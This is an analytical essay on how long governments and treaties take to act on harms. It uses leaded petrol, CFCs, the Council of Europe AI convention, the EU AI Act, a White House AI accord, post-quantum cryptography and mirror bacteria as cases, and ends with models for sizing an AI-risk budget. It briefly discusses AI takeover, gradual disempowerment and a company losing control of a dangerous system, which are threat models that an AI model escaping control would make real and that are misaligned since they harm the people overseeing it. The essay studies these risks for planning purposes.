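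The number of producers only partly explains how long a decision takes. Few companies made CFCs, which kept the negotiations manageable, but few made lead additives either. The European Environment Agency argues that monopolies in leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs all prolonged the harm, partly by holding back alternatives. A few producers can organise effectively against a rule, but they can also drop their opposition all at once, as DuPont did when it had a CFC replacement to sell. Innospec, one of the last makers of lead additives, had no such incentive, and in 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing foreign officials to keep its product in use.

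All three are antisocial harms. The European Environment Agency says the costs of prevention are usually tangible, immediate and easy to assign to somebody, while the harms from doing nothing are vague and far off. It considers a lack of political will even more important in these histories than a lack of trusted information. That is right for asbestosis, which doctors understood 70 years before the EU banned asbestos, but less obviously right for leaded petrol, where the industry's hold on research kept trusted information scarce.

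Like CFCs, AI has few leading producers, and a safety method that left models just as useful would be the equivalent of a good substitute. But nothing equivalent to an air sample can show whether a model is safe, and monitoring is getting harder. Another cause of delay that the agency identified applies closely to AI. By the time researchers confirm a harm, the technology has often changed, and people assume that the new version is safe. Anthropic, for example, had begun releasing the successors to its July models by the time METR's review of the July models came out.

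### Cases chosen for being late

The agency collected these histories because action came late, so the average of the three totals would be a poor estimate of how long a typical decision takes. The sample leaves out quick decisions, such as governments' 1995 agreement to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, which they reached before anyone had used such weapons in battle.

The collection also looks back at harms that turned out to be real. A fast decision can be a mistake, as in 1976, when the US government feared a swine flu epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The epidemic never came, and some of those vaccinated developed a paralysing nerve disorder. The European Environment Agency reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four, which suggests that regulators seldom act against harmless technologies, though it doesn't show how long they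 usually take to act against harmful ones.

The totals are also biased in the other direction, because they include only decisions that somebody eventually made. A harm that governments are still ignoring has no end date to enter in the table.

### How long treaties take

Treaties give a less selective sample, at least for the stage between conclusion and entry into force. Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that works on intellectual-property policy, listed both dates for 50 international agreements. The median gap was 3.56 years for agreements on intellectual property and 1.86 years for the others, which cover subjects such as climate change, tobacco and landmines. The list has the landmine ban taking effect in 2009 instead of 1999, but correcting this lowers the second median only to 1.81 years.

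Neither median includes the years of negotiation before the agreement or the years of compliance afterwards. Both also leave out treaties that were not yet in force when the list was compiled. One of these, a convention on which courts should hear international business disputes, took ten years to enter into force. Some treaties never enter into force, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, is still not in force thirty years later. It requires 44 named countries to ratify it (formally accept it as binding), and several, including the United States and China, have not.

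Most treaties set an easier condition for taking effect. Those on the list needed between two and 50 ratifications, usually from any countries. An AI treaty on those terms could take effect quickly without the United States or China, but it could do little about a danger that comes mainly from companies in those two countries. If the treaty required both to ratify, it could fail to take effect, as the test ban has.

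Diplomats often get round such deadlocks with a *framework convention*, which sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The Montreal Protocol grew out of a framework signed in Vienna in 1985. It initially required only a 50% cut in CFCs, and governments tightened it in 1990 and 1992 as the evidence and the substitutes improved. The United Nations climate convention of 1992 took the same approach and entered into force in under two years, but yearly carbon dioxide emissions have since risen by more than half.

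In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas suggest that a framework convention may be the most workable kind of treaty for AI. They warn that it could be as ineffective as many earlier conventions unless it has a wide scope and includes firm obligations from the start on points where countries already agree. That is sensible advice, but those points may not be the ones that matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

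### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has already written one binding treaty on AI. In September 2019 it set up a committee to study whether such a treaty was feasible. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes what followed. The committee published its feasibility study in December 2020 and a list of possible contents for the treaty a year later. A second committee then took over the drafting, but European Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU countries gave them a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

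Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, so the real bargaining took about a year out of nearly five, and preparation and waiting took the rest. A planner who wants to shorten decision time might therefore gain more by getting governments to settle their positions early than by making the negotiations more efficient.

The convention opened for signature in September 2024. At the ceremony, the Council of Europe's Secretary General hoped that ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. The EU was the first to ratify, 20 months later, in May 2026. The Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories the following month. In October, the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed the EU's ratification as the only one. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, and three must come from Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not.

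Even if the other four had arrived in December 2026, entry into force could not have come before April 2027. That is more than seven and a half years after the first committee started work and nearly three years after adoption. The usual time from adoption to entry into force is about two years.

The convention's text is also modest. Many EU governments preferred a treaty that many countries would sign to a stricter one that few would. American negotiators, who had no national AI law to build on, wanted it to cover only the public sector. Countries that join can choose how they deal with private companies, and national security uses are exempt. Hoxtell expects these exemptions to limit the convention's effect. China took no part. Even with full compliance, the convention would do little to stop a company from losing control of a dangerous system, so the seven and a half years it took are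 probably a low estimate of how long a treaty that could prevent this would take.

### The EU AI Act and the White House accord

The EU can make binding law faster than countries can make treaties because it already has a parliament and courts, and can outvote reluctant members. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act became law in June 2024 and entered into force that August, but the Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, until August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal. The Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

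The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them after ChatGPT arrived. If the length of software task that AI can complete, as measured by METR, doubled every seven months throughout, it grew more than 500-fold between the proposal and the first day of enforcement. Hoxtell describes the underlying difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the sociologist David Collingridge. Early on, nobody knows enough about a technology's effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change.

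Compliance takes even longer. Companies that put a general-purpose model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply, more than six years after the proposal.

American policy has relied on promises. Fortune (2026) reported that in May President Trump called off signing an executive order on frontier AI models because he disliked the text and didn't want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China. He later signed an order without a ceremony, and participation was voluntary. On 29 September, he and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding" and that calls for four layers of controls and auditing.

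The accord itself had no dates. The government's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The dates followed on 3 December and are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place. The time from signing to the last deadline is four months, about a sixteenth of the time the EU needed.

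The two are not equivalent, because companies that miss the accord's deadlines face no penalty, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The six companies do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese company. OpenAI's promise of computing power for its Superalignment team showed that a company may break a voluntary commitment when keeping it becomes expensive.

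DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The company was free to judge the evidence itself, and it did not announce a phase-out until March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

Promises can still be a useful first step. Auditors who start work in 2027 could find out which tests are practical, and a later law could then make those tests compulsory without years of preparation. Basu reports that the accord refers vaguely to future laws, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". But David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as all that was needed. If enough politicians agree with him, the accord could delay a binding rule by making one seem unnecessary.

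A planner should therefore count a voluntary promise in the basic test only if the companies would have reason to keep it even under pressure from competitors. If the remedy is costly, the planner should use the time it takes to get a binding rule as the decision time.

### What to enter in the basic test

The next table applies these durations to the forecasts used earlier. It shows the chance that a decision process started now will finish before transformative AI arrives (in Toby Ord's forecast) or before AI is as good as top experts (in Daniel Kokotajlo's spring forecast). These chances apply if a remedy already exists, and any research still needed would lower them.

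| If the decision takes as long as | Years | Chance of being in time: Ord | Chance of being in time: Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The EU AI Act, proposal to enforcement | 5.3 | 78% | 42% |
| The Council of Europe convention, at the earliest | 7.6 | 66% | 33% |
| The earlier examples | 12 | 50% | 22% |
| CFCs, warning to compliance in industrialised countries | 22 | 36% | 12% |
| Leaded petrol in the United States | 71 | 14% | 2% |

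The first row is a reasonable starting point for a rule that one government can impose on companies it already controls. Twelve years seems fair for a binding agreement among several countries, though perhaps a little optimistic. The ozone treaties took 11 years to get from the Vienna framework in 1985 to compliance in the richer countries, even with a substitute in sight and newspapers reporting the damage. The last two rows show that accepted evidence may not settle the matter when the leading producers expect to lose money and the victims can't tell that anyone has harmed them.

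### Whether a crisis would speed things up

Some people expect AI politics to move much faster than any of this once something frightening happens. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major decisions come in short "windows", when a pressing problem, a ready-made policy and a favourable political mood coincide. A disaster can suddenly open such a window. The economist Milton Friedman thought that only a crisis, real or perceived, produces real change, and that the response depends on the ideas already available.

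There is good evidence that governments can act quickly after an alarming event. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days. By the end of September, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and it entered into force in October, six months after the explosion. The White House accord may be a smaller example. Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and it went from signature to dated commitments in about nine weeks.

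However, both of those decisions required little sacrifice. A government that reports an accident suffers some embarrassment, and a company that signs a page of principles gives up less. Governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of nuclear power stations until 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion. A crisis seems to speed up the easy parts of a decision far more than the parts that require real sacrifice.

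A more serious difficulty is that slow-acting harm may not produce a crisis in time. Leaded petrol harmed far more people than Chernobyl did, but after the refinery deaths of the 1920s it caused no comparable sudden disaster. The many deaths from asbestos did eventually alarm the public, but mesothelioma often appears 30 or 40 years after exposure, so people who had already breathed the dust kept dying long after the bans. The European Environment Agency describes decades-long "pipelines" of harm that nobody could stop by the time they saw it. Gradual disempowerment could work the same way, without any single dramatic event. A sudden AI takeover would certainly be a crisis, but people might no longer be able to pass laws in response.

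Suppose a remedy is ready and 20 years remain. The decision would normally take 25 years, but only five after a crisis, so a crisis has to come within the first 15 years. If the chance of a suitable crisis is 5% a year, the chance that one comes in time is 54%. If the harm is well hidden and the yearly chance is only 2%, the chance of one in time is 26%. A government that had drafted the law and trained inspectors beforehand might respond in one year instead of five. A crisis as late as year 19 would then be soon enough, and the chances of one in time would rise to 62% and 32%.

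Even with ozone depletion, people had less warning than it might seem. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that the chemical industry could have used compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He thought this would have caused an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before anyone knew enough chemistry to explain it.

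## Two cases that can be timed: internet encryption and mirror bacteria

Researchers warned about internet encryption and mirror bacteria before anybody could break the encryption or make the bacteria, so the time available can be compared with the time the work takes. Asbestos, leaded petrol and CFCs, by contrast, were already on sale when scientists warned about them. Organisations are now installing a remedy for the encryption problem, while the proposed remedy for mirror bacteria is never to make them.

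### Thirty years from a warning to a standard

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the two computers have to agree on a secret key even though others may be listening. They do this with *public-key cryptography*, which relies on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product.

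In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, showed that a quantum computer could reverse such calculations quickly. A quantum computer uses the quantum behaviour of atoms or tiny circuits to do some calculations far faster than ordinary computers can. Nobody had built a useful one at the time. Seven years later, researchers at IBM ran Shor's method on a very small quantum computer and split 15 into its factors, 3 and 5.

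*Post-quantum cryptography* uses codes that run on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. Robert McEliece invented a promising scheme in 1978, but its keys were too large for most uses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an open competition for better schemes in December 2016. It received 82 entries, accepted 69 as complete, and invited cryptographers everywhere to attack them. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke one of the surviving candidates in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, thirty years after Shor's discovery.

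Thirty years was therefore enough for the research, and the organised part took less than eight years. An earlier competition might have finished sooner, but it might also have chosen worse codes, because much of the mathematics behind the main standards dates from 2005 or later.

### Mosca's inequality

A spy can record encrypted messages today and wait for a machine that can read them. This is known as "harvest now, decrypt later", according to NIST, as summarised by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that it has already begun.

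Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, turned this into a simple rule. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years it takes to switch to new codes, and z the number of years until somebody can break the old ones. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital needs eight years to switch to a new code, and the old one will stay secure for 15. In year seven, the hospital sends a patient's records using the old code. The records should stay secret for 25 years, until year 32, but a spy who recorded the transmission can read them in year 15.

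The table gives the result for three kinds of data, with a switch that takes eight years. It assumes that somebody has recorded everything.

| Data | Must stay secret for | Exposed if the codes break in 15 years | Exposed if they break in 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card details | 3 years | Nothing | Anything sent in the last 3 years of the switch |
| Tax records | 10 years | Anything sent in the last 3 years of the switch | Everything sent until the switch ends, and in the 2 years before it began |
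| Medical records | 25 years | Everything sent until the switch ends, and in the 10 years before it began | Everything sent until the switch ends, and in the 17 years before it began |

Mosca's inequality is the basic test applied to a case where the research is already finished. The switch is the last part of the decision time. The time to harm is z − x, because data sent any later must still be secret when the codes break. If the codes last for 15 years, the time to harm for the tax records is five years, so an eight-year switch finishes three years late. For the medical records, it ran out ten years ago. A faster switch would protect future patients, but not messages that a spy has already copied.

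Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, are mostly less urgent. Nobody can use a future machine to forge a signature today, so x is close to zero. Exceptions include equipment such as satellites, which may have to rely on the same signature system for decades.

Nobody knows z. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that someone would break a common form of public-key encryption by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. An organisation that took 2031 as its deadline would have made a mistake, because by that estimate it had a one in two chance of being too late.

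The estimates can also change without anyone building a better machine. In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking that form of encryption would take 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. By 2025, Gidney had reduced the figure to fewer than one million by using better methods.

### Why the switch takes so long

Replacing an encryption code sometimes takes only a software update. People who use well-run online services and automatic updates get the new codes without doing anything. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in December 2026 that post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of UK internet traffic.

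The remaining 30% could take much longer. Organisations have to find every place where they use the old codes, including in equipment that nobody can update. Replacing SHA-1, a method of making digital fingerprints of files, has been slow. Researchers published a serious weakness in it in 2005, but the main web browsers accepted it for website security until 2017. NIST has given US agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it altogether.

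The US government aimed to finish most of its post-quantum switch by 2035, at an estimated cost of about $7 billion. In June 2026, President Trump brought part of this forward in an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). The most important civilian federal systems must use the new codes for agreeing on keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Those dates are 36 and 37 years after Shor's discovery.

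NIST has until the end of 2027 to complete a pilot project on some of its own systems. In October 2026, more than two years after the standards came out, it issued a roadmap to help other organisations plan their switch (Dille, *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards*, 2026). Delays like this can add years even to a well-funded programme that already has a solution.

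### The deadline moves in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. AI companies had told the government about discoveries that affected some codes in current use. The NSA and two other federal bodies said these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A cryptography researcher called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare" (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, 2026). Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

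Three days later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that the discoveries came from researchers at the two companies who, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected codes and are withholding their methods. They said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

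The two companies have brought their own switch forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, and their critical systems will finish sooner. Governments have changed their dates less. Britain's cyber agency kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, though Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid and said the timetable was not optional. A US rule requiring quantum-resistant codes in new national security purchases was already due to start on 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

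The encryption case is fairly strong evidence that a deadline can suddenly get closer while people are still adopting a solution. For thirty years, cryptographers had mostly worried about quantum computers. A planner who tracked only the number of qubits would have missed the threat from AI doing mathematics.

Outsiders cannot tell how far the deadline moved. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they advised businesses to move quickly. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The deadline may have moved a long way, or it may have moved modestly and led two cautious companies to act early.

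As the companies pointed out, the weaknesses had also been in the codes all along, so someone else could have found them earlier and kept quiet. For data that spies have already recorded, the true deadline may always have been earlier than the official estimates.

A planner can allow for surprises like this by considering how long the work will remain unfinished. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that somebody finds a way to break the old codes. If the switch to new codes ends in 2035, nine years from now, there is a 24% chance that the old ones will be broken before it is finished. If it ends in 2030, the chance is 11%. Finishing earlier is worthwhile even if the best estimate for when quantum computers will be able to break the old codes is 2040.

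The finished research was valuable too. If the companies had made their discovery in 2016, when NIST's competition was just starting, there would have been no tested standard to switch to. An emergency effort would probably have taken less than eight years, but it might have picked the code that was broken in an hour.

### Doubts about the replacement

Anthropic had caused a separate alarm a few days earlier by publishing a new quantum attack on some problems involving *lattices*, the regular grids of points behind two of NIST's new standards. The company found the attack with AI assistance. Otto reported that the company said the attack posed no practical danger but left it "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

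In their *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that the new attack needs far more computation against the actual standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The attack matters because it shows that making the codes larger in a certain way would add much less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. The group expects someone to improve the attack soon, but does not know whether this will make the standards any easier to break.

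The group still recommends switching, because a quantum computer could break the old codes with far less effort. It also advises organisations to combine codes based on different mathematics and to build systems that let them replace any code quickly. This flexibility costs money now but shortens the next switch. If replacing a code took one year instead of eight, the tax records in the example would be safe even if the old codes lasted only 11 more years.

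### The warning about mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms that are mirror images of each other. All known living things build their proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A *mirror bacterium* would have all of these reversed. None exists in nature, and nobody has made one.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria. A 299-page technical report supported their article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The signatories included two Nobel laureates, Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, and several had worked towards making mirror cells. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been part of a government-funded project to develop a mirror cell and gave up that work.

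The main worry is that immune systems would respond poorly to mirror bacteria, because they recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. To mount a full response, the body cuts up an invader's proteins and displays the pieces to its immune cells. The enzymes that do the cutting would have trouble gripping mirror proteins, much as a right hand doesn't fit a left glove. People, animals and plants might all be vulnerable to the same mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it.

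Some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary bacteria can grow on them. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium could find enough of these nutrients to spread, even though it would struggle to digest much of the other food around it.

Chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and short stretches of DNA, but not a working mirror cell. In an article published at the end of 2024, scientists estimated that the ability to make mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. That puts the earliest date at the end of 2034, eight years from now. AI could bring that date forward if it speeds up laboratory work as well as analysis.

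Since the warning, the non-profit Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has supported research on the risks and helped organise international meetings, including conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror organisms. The committee can advise governments but not bind them, so a worldwide ban would still have to pass through the slowest stages of decision-making.

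### Whether refraining is quicker than inventing a defence

A defence would have to be ready before anyone made the organism. If it took 17 years, the figure often quoted for medical research to reach patients, it would arrive nine years after the earliest date the organism might be made. Even then, drugs might save people and some farm animals, but nobody could treat every forest and meadow. Some research on defences could also increase the danger if it required mirror components that would help someone build a whole cell.

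Refraining from building mirror bacteria needs almost no research time, so the whole eight years is available for decisions. A single government could probably make a binding rule in time, since the EU took just over five years to get from its AI proposal to enforcement. A binding agreement among several countries, at 12 years, would be four years late.

Scientists can act faster than governments. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues asked researchers to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and in June 1976, less than two years after the request, the US National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the work it funded.

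But voluntary restraint does not always last. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos until scientists had resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created such babies.

Treaties can fail in the same way. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, which is quick for an arms treaty. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention already forbids making mirror bacteria as a weapon, but it allows work for peaceful purposes and has no inspectors.

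A ban on building mirror bacteria can therefore begin quickly, but people have to keep to it for as long as somebody could build one. If the chance that someone breaks the ban is 0.5% a year, it is 14% over thirty years and 39% over a century. The yearly chance would probably rise as equipment gets cheaper. A ban might be best understood as a way to gain time to develop defences, because it could be impossible to get a mirror bacterium back under control once it escaped.

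Banning mirror bacteria now costs very little because no industry sells them, whereas AI companies earn billions from the systems they would have to hold back.

### Scientists who think restrictions are premature

Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared restricting this research to banning the transistor out of worry about cybercrime thirty years later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China has made large mirror enzymes, has argued against halting research on mirror molecules because a complete mirror organism is still far off.

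Their objection is stronger against a broad ban than against a narrow one. Mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who issued the warning did not want to stop that work. A mirror bacterium might make such molecules more cheaply, but chemists can produce many of them without one, whereas the transistor had enormous uses that nothing else could match.

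Much of the danger is unproven, as sceptics say, and nobody can safely release a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads. But researchers can expose immune cells to mirror proteins and test how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients without handedness. If the results are reassuring, governments can lift a ban, just as American officials relaxed their rules on recombinant DNA within a few years of issuing them.

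Deciding where a ban should begin is harder. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would be very useful for making drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Banning only the finished organism protects the useful research but may leave little time to react. If it took two years to make a mirror cell once mirror ribosomes were widely available, a government that waited until then to start a five-year decision process would finish three years too late.

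## Setting the size of the budget

Refraining from making mirror bacteria costs almost nothing, but making AI safe requires paying for researchers, computers and officials. Planners can set a budget by asking how much a lower risk is worth, or by estimating how many people are needed and what each costs. For AI, the first method can give hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while the second gives a few billion, at least to begin with.

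### The value of a statistical life

The best-known estimate from above is in Stanford economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts with the *value of a statistical life*, which US government agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, which is roughly the agencies' figure. This value describes how people treat small risks of death, and hardly anyone would accept that amount in exchange for certain death.

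At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger is up to twenty years away, people could pay about 5% of GDP a year to remove it. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease with a mortality of around 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

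### Deriving the budget

Jones imagines a typical person who divides their income between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk, x. The chance of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person enjoys the rest of their life, which has a value of V. The person chooses x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction they get from consumption now, and β reduces the value of the future by 1% a year.

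At the best choice, the last dollar does as much good either way. The satisfaction it would bring as consumption, u′(c), equals the value of the extra chance of survival it buys, −δ′(x) × βV. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing them by c × u′(c) gives

x ÷ c = [−δ′(x) × x ÷ δ(x)] × δ(x) × [βV ÷ (c × u′(c))]

or, in words,

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks it is at least 0.01, so that 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He takes 1% as the risk. A life worth $10 million is worth about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year ($56,000). The lower bound is therefore

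0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

### The baseline, the simulations and the case for spending nothing

The effectiveness of spending changes as spending grows, so Jones also solves a fuller version of the model that accounts for this. He assumes that the danger comes after ten years, that money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the results.

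| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 |
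| The danger comes after 5 years | 16.9 |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

More effective spending doesn't always justify a bigger budget. The best budget is smaller when money achieves very little, and also when it achieves so much that less is needed. Having longer to prepare lowers the best yearly budget but raises the total. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, while spending 10.2% a year for twenty years costs about two.

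Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk at random from 0% to 2% and varying most of the other assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of the simulations, at least 1% of GDP in 65%, and between those levels in only about 2%.

Jones's drafts of January and March 2025 give the same 15.8% and 8.3% figures, but his wording became more cautious. He described spending at least 1.8% as "likely optimal" in January and wrote that it "could be optimal" in March. In the abstract of his published chapter, he still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios. He was still giving the same simulation results in January 2026, according to Gilson (2026) of Stanford's business school.

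The model's best budget is zero if the product of three numbers is below 1: the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP; the number of years of spending; and the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, the whole risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and a life is worth about 120 years' consumption by the time the danger arrives, so removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years' GDP (0.5% × 120). Spending lasts ten years, and a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, so the product is 3. It would fall below 1 if money could remove only a tenth of the whole risk, or if the whole risk were 0.1%.

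### Why these percentages look too high

A simple check using Jones's own value of life puts the cost of the baseline budget at about four times its benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The drafts count ten years' income as one unit of spending, but they value a life at 180 times a single year's consumption. This makes the benefit ten times too large compared with the cost. When cost and benefit use the same units, the 15.8% budget is right for a risk of 10%, and the 8.3% budget for a risk of 5%. The lower bound falls from 1.8% to 0.18% of consumption a year for ten years. With a risk of 1% and the other baseline assumptions, the best budget is zero. Spending becomes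 worthwhile when the risk reaches about 2.4%, and a budget of 1% of GDP requires a risk of about 2.6%.

Many people think the risk is higher than that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates and expects the danger within about ten years can still defend a budget of several per cent of GDP. But Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the survey's questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

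The model is also unreliable for the first few billion dollars. Jones set his curve by guessing what an entire year's GDP would achieve, and on that curve the first billion is hardly more effective than the hundredth. If the first billion is worth spending, so are many more, which is why so few of the simulations gave a small budget. In most fields, early money goes to the best people and the most promising ideas, and later money achieves less. A modest budget could therefore be well worth spending even where the model gives zero.

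### The case without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for roads and pollution, is enough to justify spending on existential risk. Some philosophers instead justify this spending by the enormous number of future people whose lives extinction would prevent. Shulman and Thornley think that counting those possible lives fully would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on people today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would reject.

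Shulman and Thornley consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, costing the United States less than $400 billion. They assume it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in every nine, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive.

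These are cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, and with a mid-range value of life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. But the reduction is a judgement, which they defend by asking readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them.

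AI accounts for very little of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, or $1 billion a year, while Jones's figure of 1% of US GDP is now more than $310 billion a year. Jones estimates how much it would be worth spending if money kept reducing the risk, whereas Shulman and Thornley add up the cost of things that people already know how to fund. A planner needs Shulman and Thornley's kind of figure to write next year's budget and Jones's kind to judge how far it should grow.

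Governments may not pay to reduce a risk even when analysis supports doing so. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) estimates that US spending of about $3 billion on asteroid deflection reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's method would suggest. Yet only 9% of Americans surveyed thought NASA should not do this work.

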